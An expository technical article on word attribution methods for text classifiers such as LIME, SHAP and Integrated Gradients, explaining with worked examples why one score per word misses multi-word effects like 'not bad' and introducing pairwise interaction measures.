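# Word-by-word explanations of text classifiers and the multi-word patterns they miss

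## How methods such as LIME and SHAP score the words of a text

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, for example film reviews into positive and negative, emails into spam and ordinary mail, or forum posts by topic. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular review was classified as negative. Word attribution methods instead give each word in a single text a number, the word score, meant to show how far that word pushed the classifier's output up or down. The best known are LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all from 2016 and 2017. Users usually see the text with some words highlighted in one colour and some in another.

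A word-by-word explanation gives each word one number, so it cannot show an effect that words have only together, as in "not bad" or "3 out of 10". It also covers only one text, while a classifier in use may process millions, and a person has time to look at only a few.

### The output, and the output without a word

Software first cuts a text into tokens, the units that the model takes as input. A token is a word or a piece of a word, but for simplicity this section treats each word as one token. The classifier, $f$, then returns a number for each class, either a probability between 0 and 1 or a logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. With two classes, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5 and a logit of 2 to about 0.88. The choice of scale matters because contributions that add up on one scale will not add up on the other.

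*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which concern the output for one input, from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour across a dataset. It also distinguishes post-hoc methods, which explain a finished model without changing it, from building a model simple enough to need no separate explanation, such as a short decision tree. Word attribution as described here is local and post-hoc.

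Most of these methods use masking, which means they delete some words, or replace them with a neutral symbol, and measure how the output changes. Let $N$ be the full set of words in a text, numbered from 1 to $d$. For any subset $S$, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the words in $S$ remain. Then $v(N)$ is the ordinary output $f(x)$, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output when no words remain.

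That definition requires a choice about what replaces a missing word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists three common options. The first replaces the word with a fixed reference, such as a placeholder symbol. The second substitutes material from other inputs and averages the outputs. The third averages only over inputs that could plausibly contain the remaining words. If "York" is masked in "New York", the second option replaces it with arbitrary words, while the third uses mostly words that do follow "New", including "York". The resulting scores can differ greatly, and Sarpong and Commey say that the definition of $v$ is often the most consequential choice in the branch of the field that includes SHAP.

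Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the two-word review "great fun" a 0.90 probability of being positive. It gives 0.80 for "great" alone, 0.70 for "fun" alone and 0.50 for the empty text.

### LIME: a linear model fitted to damaged copies

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) bases LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. LIME therefore generates inputs close to the one being explained, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear model to the outputs. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

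For text, the method first reduces the input to a bag of words, a record of the distinct words present, without their order. A text with $d$ distinct words becomes a vector of $d$ ones, and changing an entry to zero means removing that word. The explanation uses only the presence or absence of each word, though the classifier may use word order or any other information.

LIME next makes copies of the text with words deleted, 5,000 by default. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes how the standard implementation does this. For each copy, it draws a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, the number of distinct words in the text, with every value equally likely. It then deletes $s$ of those distinct words at random. If "good" occurs ten times and is selected, all ten occurrences disappear. An average copy lacks about half of the distinct words, so the "neighbourhood"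 consists largely of texts that no one would write.

The classifier then returns an output for every copy, and LIME gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original:

$$\pi(z') = \exp\left(-\frac{D(\mathbf{1}, z')^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z'$ is the copy's vector of ones and zeros, $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector for the original text, $D$ is the cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors, and the width $\sigma$ sets how fast the weight falls. The weight depends only on how many words are missing, not which ones. With the default width, which the code lists as 25, a copy of a 20-word text gets a weight of 0.98 if it lacks 2 words, 0.50 if it lacks 10 and 0.02 if it lacks 18.

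Finally LIME looks for the linear function $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$ that minimises the weighted squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi) = \sum_{z'} \pi(z')\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z$ is the damaged text that belongs to $z'$. At most $K$ of the coefficients may differ from zero, because people cannot take in a list of hundreds. Ribeiro and colleagues pick the $K$ words with lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then refit those words by least squares. The standard implementation fits by ridge regression, which mildly penalises large coefficients; with 5,000 copies and a few dozen words the penalty hardly matters. The coefficient $w_i$ is the word score. In 2016 the whole procedure took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest of 1,000 trees.

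Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of copies grows. If the classifier is itself linear, each score is close to the word's true coefficient times its weight in the text, as it should be. But the scores can also depend on the width $\sigma$, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their experiments, the score of the word "came" was negative at a narrow width and positive at a wider one, with the same model and text.

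Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2016 that any choice of representation leaves some model behaviours that an explanation can't capture. Their example is an image classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent image patches can't express that rule, because the tone covers the whole image. Similarly, a bag of words can't express a rule that depends on word order. Ribeiro and colleagues added that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the linear fit matches the model on the altered copies of the input and showing that figure to the user.

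### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. A second family of methods derives its scores from stated requirements, using a result from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how the members of a team should divide a joint payoff when each subset of the team would have earned a known amount. In the translation to text, the words are the team and $v(S)$ is what a subset earns. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

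$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket holds the change in output when word $i$ joins the words in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly those words come before $i$ if the words arrive in random order. So the Shapley value is the average change that a word brings about on arrival, over all possible orders. (These are orders of arrival in the calculation; every word keeps its place in the sentence.)

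The words in "great fun" can be added to an empty text in two orders. Adding "great" first raises the output from 0.50 to 0.80, and adding it second raises the output from 0.70 to 0.90. Its Shapley value is the mean of these increases, 0.30 and 0.20, which is 0.25. Adding "fun" raises the output by 0.20 if it comes first and 0.10 if it comes second, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.40, the difference between the outputs for the full text and the empty text.

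Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this into the mainstream under the name SHAP, for Shapley Additive Explanations. They considered every method whose explanation has the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z'_i,$$

a constant plus one separate number for each word present. They then proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The scores must add up to the model's output. A feature absent from the input must get zero. And if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, its score must not fall. The proof takes $v$ as given, however, so two people can both report "the" Shapley value of a word and still disagree because they mask differently. SHAP's own $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the features in $S$. In practice software usually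 approximates it by treating the features as independent, which words are not.

The exact calculation needs the output for every subset, and a text of 20 words has 1,048,576 of them. SHAP is therefore in practice a set of ways to estimate Shapley values. The general-purpose one, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's regression with the penalty removed and a different weight for each subset:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

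Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full text, which forces the fitted linear model to match the classifier's output on both. Between these extremes the weights are symmetric, so in a 20-word text, a copy that keeps one word counts as much as a copy that keeps nineteen. Under LIME's default weights, the nineteen-word copy counts more than a hundred times as much as the one-word copy. Lundberg and Lee point out that with LIME's weights, the regression does not recover Shapley values and violates at least one of the conditions that Shapley values satisfy.

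### Leave-one-out, gradients and Integrated Gradients

Leave-one-out is the simplest masking method. Remove one word, keep the rest, and record the drop:

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Removing one word at a time takes only $d+1$ calls to the model for a text of $d$ words. For "great fun" this gives scores of 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to less than the 0.40 that Shapley values distribute. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied the idea to sentiment models, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores because the model did better without them, such as "skip" in the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity".

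Gradient times input avoids masking altogether. A neural network represents each token as a vector of numbers, its embedding $e_i$, and standard software can compute the gradient: how fast the output changes when those numbers change slightly. The score is the product of the two, summed over the coordinates:

$$\phi_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(e).$$

For a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives the product of coefficient and feature value. For other models, this method can miss a decisive feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a one-variable function that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives no credit to the only variable.

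Integrated Gradients is their repair. It starts from a baseline $e'$ that represents the absence of any signal, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\phi_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} f\bigl(e' + \alpha(e - e')\bigr)\, d\alpha.$$

For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline in which every embedding is zero. No real text has these embeddings, but the paper argues that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a zero vector is a natural way to represent an unimportant word. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Between 20 and 300 steps along the line from the baseline to the input usually approximate the integral of the gradients to within 5 per cent, and a user can check this by summing the scores and comparing the total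 with that difference.

The 2017 paper also argued that its method was the only one with certain desirable properties, but other researchers have since found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved that the method is unique under four different sets of conditions, each within a specified class of methods. Uniqueness under one set of conditions does not make other methods' scores wrong. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller value, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

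| Method | Word score | Needs from the model | Scores add up to the change from the baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | coefficient in a weighted linear fit | 5,000 outputs by default | not in general |
| SHAP | average change on arrival, over all orders | $2^d$ outputs if exact, far fewer if sampled | yes |
| Leave-one-out | drop when the word goes | $d+1$ outputs | not in general |
| Gradient times input | embedding times gradient | one gradient calculation | only for linear models |
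| Integrated Gradients | accumulated gradient along a line | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | yes |

These methods work differently, but each gives the user one number per word. Any such list provably discards information. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged this limitation of their own method, writing in their conclusion that "we have not addressed the interactions between the input features".

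### "Posting" and "Host"

One score per word is enough to explain a prediction when individual words cause it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in the 20 Newsgroups collection of forum messages. Its features were unigrams, which are single words taken without their neighbours. It labelled 94 per cent of the held-out posts correctly, which would have led most people to trust it.

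LIME's explanation of one post labelled "Atheism" gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". None of these words is related to religion, and "Posting" and "Host" come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training texts, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but may not hold elsewhere. The accuracy test could not reveal this because the held-out posts came from the same collection and had the same headers. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of frequent posters.

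The case suits the method unusually well because each suspicious word is absurd as evidence on its own. A reader needs no further context to see that "Host" is a bad reason for calling a post atheist. The word scores raised a suspicion about one post. The figures of 22 and 99 per cent come from counts over the whole training set and would not appear in an explanation of a single text.

Integrated Gradients has produced similar results. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. It mostly highlighted sensible triggers, such as "how many" for a number, but it also highlighted "charles" for yes/no questions.

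### Where the methods stand in 2026

By January 2025, more than 21,000 papers had cited LIME. Knab and colleagues catalogue nearly fifty variants and sort the complaints behind them into five groups. The damaged copies may not represent the model's behaviour near the input, the linear model may fit badly, users may find the output hard to interpret, repeated runs may disagree, and the computation may be slow. Only two of the variants are designed for text. One uses the model's internal attention weights to narrow the sampling and save time. The other replaces words with similar ones, whereas LIME deletes them. Half of the variants have no public code, and many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, so after nearly a decade there is still no agreed successor.

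Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same output was below 0.5. They take this to mean that each method measures something slightly different, depending on its baseline, way of masking and weights, rather than that most of the methods are broken. They say a heatmap published without those details can be interpreted in more than one way, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. For text, they say the main difficulty is that token scores ignore how words combine into the meaning of a sentence.

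Generative language models raise a prior problem. A classifier returns one number per class, and attribution divides that number. A chatbot returns paragraphs, and may return different ones the next time. If the task is closed-ended, say a yes/no answer, the logit of "yes" can play the part of $f$ and everything above still applies. For open-ended answers, Sarpong and Commey treat attribution as an unsolved problem with four parts:

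- what counts as the output to explain (a token, a whole sequence, the correctness of the answer);
- what counts as a feature (a token, a sentence, a retrieved document);
- what the many model calls cost at the scale of a trillion parameters;
- how to credit worked examples that the user put into the prompt.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) takes a similar view of Shapley values, finding no well-founded theory of them for open-ended generation.

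*TokenShapley* (2025) adapts Shapley values to score the tokens of a source passage for their part in a model's answer. It avoids computing over the $2^d$ subsets by using a nearest-neighbour model, for which Shapley values take only polynomial time. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), the method takes the network's internal state for each generated token, measures its distance to the state at every position in the passage, and computes Shapley values from those distances. The scores therefore divide up similarity between internal states, not the change in the answer when a word is missing. To score a longer segment, the 2026 comparison sets negative token values to zero and adds up the rest, so even a whole sentence's score is a sum over single tokens.

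## Additivity: what a list of word scores leaves out

A list of word scores fully describes how a classifier treats a text only if the classifier is additive on that text, meaning that its output is a constant plus one separate contribution per word. In an additive sentiment model, "bad" lowers the output by the same amount whether or not "not" stands in front of it. The argument that word scores leave out how words act together has three steps:

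1. People read the $d$ scores of a text as an additive summary of the model's behaviour.
2. That behaviour, under deletion of words, has up to $2^d-1$ free values.
3. Models that behave differently can therefore receive the same scores.

### Whether people are right to read the scores additively

LIME's scores can be read literally as terms in a sum, because each is a coefficient in a fitted linear function. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are averages, but Sarpong and Commey write all three methods as a constant plus the scores of the words present, and say the methods differ only in how they compute those scores. In this form, a score of 0.3 suggests that removing the word should lower the output by 0.3, as Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*.

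Shapley values add up to the whole change from the empty text, and each one is a word's average contribution over the orders in which the words can be added. They aren't guaranteed to predict what happens when words are deleted. A careful user can therefore treat them as a division of credit and not use them to predict deletions. The list is then accurate, but it doesn't answer the question many users have, which is what the model would do without a given word. Careful reading also can't recover information the scores leave out. If two models receive identical lists, a user can't tell the models apart from the lists alone.

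### Counting what there is to know

A text of $d$ words has $2^d$ subsets, and the model has an output $v(S)$ for each subset $S$. Subtracting a constant from every output sets the output for the empty text to zero, which leaves $2^d-1$ values that can vary freely. A word-by-word explanation has only $d$ scores. A two-word text therefore has 2 scores for 3 values, and a twenty-word text has 20 scores for 1,048,575 values.

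The proof that Shapley values are unique, which Sarpong and Commey recount, also shows where the information goes. It uses very simple models, one for each non-empty group of words $T$. Such a model returns 1 if every word in $T$ is present and 0 otherwise, so it is an "and" over the group. Any pattern of outputs is a weighted sum of these "and" models, with exactly one set of weights $c_T$. Shapley's conditions force the credit for each "and" to go in equal parts to its members, because they are interchangeable, and force every other word to get nothing. The score of word $i$ is then

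$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

For a text of twenty words, more than a million weights go into twenty sums, so no one can recover the individual weights from the sums.

Other continuous formulas also lose information. A theorem of topology implies that when $d$ is at least 2, any continuous rule that turns $2^d-1$ free numbers into $d$ numbers must give some different inputs the same result. A discontinuous rule could in principle avoid this by interleaving the digits of a million numbers into one, but no person could read the result.

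The count is an upper limit, however. A trained classifier may use little of this freedom, and an additive one uses only $d$ values. Counting proves that some pairs of possible models get the same word scores, but examples are needed to show whether plausible models do.

### Three models with the same scores

Suppose a spam filter uses two words, A and B (say, "free" and "prize"), and the text consists of only those two words. Three versions of the filter return the following outputs.

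| Words left in the text | "A and B" | "A or B" | Half a point each |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| B only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A spammer can get past the "and" filter by dropping one of the words, but has to drop all of them to get past the "or" filter.

All three models have the same Shapley values, (½, ½). In the "and" model, A contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its average is ½. In the "or" model, it contributes 1 if first and 0 if second, which also averages ½. In the additive model, it contributes ½ either way. The same holds for B.

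Integrated Gradients needs outputs for words that are partly present, since it follows a line from the baseline to the input. A standard way to supply them is the multilinear extension, which interpolates between the four outputs in the table. If $x$ and $y$ are the degrees to which A and B are present, the three models become $xy$, $x+y-xy$ and $(x+y)/2$. From a zero baseline, both degrees rise together from 0 to 1. When both equal $\alpha$, the gradient for A is $\alpha$ in the "and" model, $1-\alpha$ in the "or" model and ½ in the additive one, and

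$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 \tfrac12\,d\alpha = \tfrac12 .$$

So Integrated Gradients also gives (½, ½) three times. It agrees with Shapley values for all models of this form, because an "and" over $p$ words has gradient $\alpha^{p-1}$ along the line, which integrates to the Shapley share of $1/p$. A real network need not match the multilinear extension between its endpoints, so its scores may differ from these.

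Word scores depend on the baseline. For the product $x_1x_2$, Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (1, 0), where the first word is already present, gives scores of (0, 1). In the spam example, this baseline gives B a score of 1 in the "and" model, 0 in the "or" model and ½ in the additive model, so B's score distinguishes the three. But A scores 0 in all of them because it doesn't change between the baseline and the input.

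Leave-one-out also gives the three models different scores. Deleting either word lowers the "and" model's output by 1, the "or" model's by 0 and the additive model's by ½, so the scores are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (½, ½). However, a filter that returns 1 for every text also gets (0, 0). Leave-one-out never tests the empty text, so its scores can't distinguish a model where either word is enough from one where neither word matters.

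Running the model once on the empty text would settle that case, but it isn't always enough with three words. One model might return 1 when at least one of A, B and C is present, and another only when at least two are. Both return 1 for the full text and 0 for the empty one. Deleting one word from the full text changes neither output, so leave-one-out gives (0, 0, 0) for both models. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients on the multilinear extension give each word a third in both. A user with all three lists and the outputs for the full and empty texts still can't tell which model produced them.

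### What LIME does with "and" and "or"

LIME's scores come from a regression on random copies of the text, so they are harder to work out by hand. Mardaoui and Garreau derived the values on which they settle when a model tests whether $p$ particular words are all present. Because LIME draws the number of deleted words uniformly, the share of words that a copy of a long text keeps is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. The probability that $p$ given words all survive is then about $1/(p+1)$. If the kernel, the function that weights the copies by closeness, is so wide that all copies count equally, their result simplifies to a score for each of the $p$ words of about

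$$6\left(\frac{1}{p+1}-\frac{1}{p+2}\right)=\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)},$$

with scores near zero for all the other words. This comes to 1 for a single word, 0.5 each for two words and 0.3 each for three. Mardaoui and Garreau call the single-word result reassuring, since a model that merely detects one word gets a score of 1 for that word and 0 elsewhere. (The paper prints $p=0$ for this case, where $p=1$ is meant.)

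They also proved that the explanations are linear in the model, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The scores for the "or" model follow, because "A or B" equals A plus B minus "A and B", so each word scores $1-0.5=0.5$. In the additive model, each word scores half of 1, which is also 0.5. With a wide kernel and a long text, LIME therefore gives the same word scores for the "and", "or" and additive models.

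The regression does produce other numbers that differ between the models. From the same formulas, the constant term is about $-0.17$ for "and", $+0.17$ for "or" and 0 for the additive model, though highlighted words don't show it. The linear fit, whose quality Ribeiro and colleagues wanted users to see, explains 75 per cent of the variance for both "and" and "or", and all of it for the additive model. A user who saw the 75 per cent figure would know that the explanation was missing something, but not what.

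The scores for "A and B" and "A or B" tie exactly only because the kernel is wide. At LIME's default width, copies with few deletions get more weight, and for a long text Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives about 0.63 for each word of "A and B" and 0.37 for each word of "A or B". These scores are closer to leave-one-out's 1 and 0, but a reader still can't tell from them which kind of model produced them, because an additive model that gives 0.63 points per word would get the same scores as "A and B".

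| Method | "A and B" | "A or B" | Half a point each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LIME, default width | 0.63, 0.63 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |

The favourable conclusion that Mardaoui and Garreau themselves drew from this analysis is fair. Their main example is a small decision tree that returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. "Food", which the tree checks first, scored highest, followed by the other two words in the tree. The remaining words stayed near zero, and the scores closely matched the theory. In the wide-kernel limit, the values are 0.7 for "food" and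 0.2 for each of the other two.

LIME's scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 show which words the model uses. Leave-one-out does worse here because the review contains all three words, and deleting any one of them doesn't change the model's output, so every word gets a score of zero. But LIME's scores don't show that "about" has no effect without "everything", or that "food" is enough by itself.

### The word scores of "not bad"

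In the spam example a user at least learns that both words matter. Negation can hide even that. Suppose a sentiment model, with positive outputs for favourable texts, returns these values:

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\text{not})=-0.2,\quad v(\text{bad})=-0.8,\quad v(\text{not bad})=+0.6.$$

The model handles the phrase sensibly. "Bad" is clearly negative, "not" alone slightly so, and "not bad" is mild praise.

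If "not" comes first, it changes the output by $-0.2$. If it comes after "bad", it raises the output from $-0.8$ to $+0.6$, a change of $+1.4$. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, $+0.6$. "Bad" changes the output by $-0.8$ if it comes first and by $+0.8$, from $-0.2$ to $+0.6$, if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.

Reading these scores additively wrongly suggests that "not" is a favourable word and that the model ignores "bad". By itself, "not" lowers the output, and deleting "bad" from the phrase takes the output from $+0.6$ to $-0.2$, which turns a favourable verdict into an unfavourable one. "Bad" scores zero because its score averages two large effects with opposite signs. Shapley's conditions guarantee a zero for any word the model ignores, but a word can also score zero because its effects cancel.

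Integrated Gradients on the multilinear extension gives the same pair of scores, and so does LIME with a wide kernel. Leave-one-out gives $+1.4$ for "not" and $+0.8$ for "bad". Each score correctly measures how much the output drops when only that word is deleted, but the two add up to 2.2, while deleting the whole phrase lowers the output by only 0.6. A user who sees "bad" highlighted as strongly favourable may well conclude that the model is broken.

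### Why transformers are not additive

Leemann and colleagues argue that transformers, the type of network behind BERT, GPT and most current language models, cannot be exactly additive except in trivial cases. Their proof uses the attention head, the central component of a transformer. For each token, the head computes a weight and a vector, called a value vector. It outputs the weighted average of these vectors, and the weights always sum to 1.

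Consider the texts "perfect", "perfect perfect", "perfect perfect perfect" and so on. Every token is the same, so every value vector is the same vector $\mathbf{v}$, and each of the $k$ copies gets weight $1/k$. The average is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{v},$$

whatever the value of $k$. The rest of the network receives identical input in each case and so produces identical output. An additive model that gives "perfect" a non-zero weight would have to change its output with every added copy. A single-layer transformer can therefore match an additive model only if the output is constant or depends on the first token alone. The argument allows the additive model to give a word different weights at different positions, and Leemann and colleagues extend it to several attention heads and several layers.

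The proof rests on assumptions that real models don't quite meet. It leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in the text. It also treats the special classification token, which BERT puts at the start of every text, as an ordinary token. In practice that token makes "perfect perfect" a mixed sequence, and its share of the attention can shrink as the text grows. The argument also compares texts of different lengths. If all texts have the same length, a head that spreads its attention evenly outputs the average of the value vectors, which is additive. The proof therefore applies when words are deleted, but it does not rule out additivity when a placeholder symbol replaces each missing word and the length stays the same.

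Leemann and colleagues argue that, even with positional embeddings, a network of realistic size could not undo the averaging for every possible sequence. They also tested unmodified models. They generated texts from a vocabulary of ten words, each with a fixed weight, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and $-1.5$ for "worst", and set the log-odds of the positive label to the sum of the weights. Small fully connected networks learned this rule fairly well, but BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 did not. Their outputs stayed almost constant as the test text repeated "perfect" more often, and adding layers did not help.

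A four-layer BERT gave 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", so in an additive model the second "perfect" would have to add 0. BERT gave $-2.6$ for "worst", so an additive model would then have to give $-2.6$ for "worst perfect" too. BERT instead gave 0.0, about halfway between its outputs for the two words.

In the same experiment, each "perfect" contributed 1.5 by construction, and SHAP roughly recovered this value for the fully connected network. For BERT and GPT-2, the SHAP scores were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. One would expect this pattern if SHAP divides a nearly constant output among more and more copies of a word. Even if the scores for these two models divide the output correctly, they don't reveal the rule that generated the data.

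### SLALOM: two numbers per word

As a replacement for the additive summary, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each token $t_i$ a value $v(t_i)$, which is the output for that token alone, and an importance $s(t_i)$, which determines how much the token counts next to others. The output for a text is the weighted average

$$F(t)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

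In one explanation of a film review, "the" has a positive value but very low importance, so almost any other word overrides it. A single score would have to combine the value and the importance.

To measure fidelity, Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens from a text and compared the change in output that each explanation predicted with the actual change. The version of SLALOM tuned for fidelity had up to 70 per cent less squared error than the closest competitor. The better additive explanations, including LIME and SHAP, had similar errors, perhaps because they had reached the limit of what one number per word can predict. Part of the gap could also come from sampling. This version of SLALOM is fitted to copies of the text with at most five deletions, while LIME's standard copies lack about half of the words.

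SLALOM's advantage is in predicting amounts. In a test that used only the ranking of the words, SLALOM and SHAP did equally well on average. SLALOM took about 4 seconds per text, while SHAP took about 12, the longest of all the methods compared.

The improvement also varies with the model. On fresh texts from the ten-word vocabulary, SLALOM's squared error was 0.07 for a one-layer BERT, compared with 0.26 for a linear model. For a one-layer GPT-2, the figures were 0.17 and 0.20.

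SLALOM captures one way words affect each other, competition for weight, but it can't represent "not bad". The values have to be the outputs for the single words, $-0.2$ and $-0.8$. Any weighted average of those lies between them, so it can't be $+0.6$ whatever the importances are. Of the three spam filters, SLALOM can represent only "A or B". For "A and B", both values would be 0, and so would their average. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM does not cover the meaning and effect of phrases, clauses or sentences.

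### Whether a model is nearly additive close to one text

The original justification for LIME was that a complicated model can still behave simply near one input. The proof about transformers doesn't refute this, since it concerns exact additivity over all texts up to a given length. A model could be far from additive over all those texts and still be almost additive for small changes to one review.

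The smallest possible change to a text is a whole word. A smooth function is approximately linear over small enough changes, including small movements of a word's embedding, but no text corresponds to those intermediate points. Deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the output by 0.8, which is enough to change the verdict, and then deleting "not" raises it by 0.2.

Most methods also don't stay close to the text. Shapley values average a word's effect over different sets of the other words, with the same total weight for each set size, from none of the other words to all of them. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline with no text in it. LIME can stay closer if the user chooses a narrower kernel, but then fewer copies carry much weight. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee that the scores will settle requires far more copies as the kernel narrows. They suspect that their bound is too pessimistic,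 but their scores varied more in an experiment with a kernel a fifth of the default width.

The defence works best for long texts in which most words contribute separately. Suppose a 20-word review contains "not bad", with the outputs given above, and 18 words whose effects add up. Leave-one-out scores then predict the effect of deleting any one word exactly. They are also exact for 189 of the 190 possible two-word deletions. The exception is deleting both "not" and "bad", where they predict a drop of 2.2 and the real drop is 0.6. On average, the additive explanation fits such small changes very well, but it is wrong about the phrase a person would ask about. A model can therefore look nearly additive when one or two words are deleted at random, even though its scores misdescribe the words that act together.

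### What the impossibility theorem proves

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A complete method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. A linear method's scores for the sum of two models are the sum of its scores for each model. If the class of models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

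When a model has a single feature, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Suppose two such models have the same output at the baseline and the same output at the input. Between those points, one model's output rises steadily, while the other's rises higher and is already falling when it reaches the input. The feature gets the same score in both models, although a small increase in it would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The score depends on the model's behavior far from the input, and a rich class of models includes some that agree far from the input but differ near it, or the reverse.

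The theorem shows that, for some models in the class, a feature's score is no guide to the model's behaviour near the input, but it doesn't show that this is true of most trained models. It concerns one feature at a time, not words acting together. It requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question, and features that vary continuously or take more than a few values. Embedding coordinates meet the condition on features, but a word that is either present or deleted doesn't, because it has only two states. The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, because they aren't complete. The experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* use tables and images, not text.

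Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That claim is different from and broader than the theorem, which shows how little a user can safely infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.

The examples in this section don't need the theorem, since a few additions with two words show that different models can share the same scores. The practical advice from Bilodeau and colleagues still applies, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know about the model and then run it on inputs that answer that question. For example, to find out whether "bad" matters in "not bad", one can delete it and run the classifier again, and the output will go from $+0.6$ to $-0.2$.

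## Interaction: measuring the joint effect of words

Deleting "bad" from "not bad" and running the classifier again shows what "bad" contributes next to "not". It takes two more runs, on "bad" alone and on the empty text, to find out whether the words act together. For any words A and B, the pairwise interaction combines the four outputs:

$$I(A,B)=v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing).$$

The interaction between words A and B is the change that A makes when B is present, $v(AB)-v(B)$, minus the change that A makes when B is absent, $v(A)-v(\varnothing)$. If A makes the same change with or without B, the interaction is zero. Swapping A and B gives the same result.

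The three spam filters, which Shapley values and Integrated Gradients could not tell apart, have three different interactions:

| Model | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(A)$ | $v(B)$ | $v(AB)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| "A or B" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Half a point each | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| "not bad" | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 | +1.6 |

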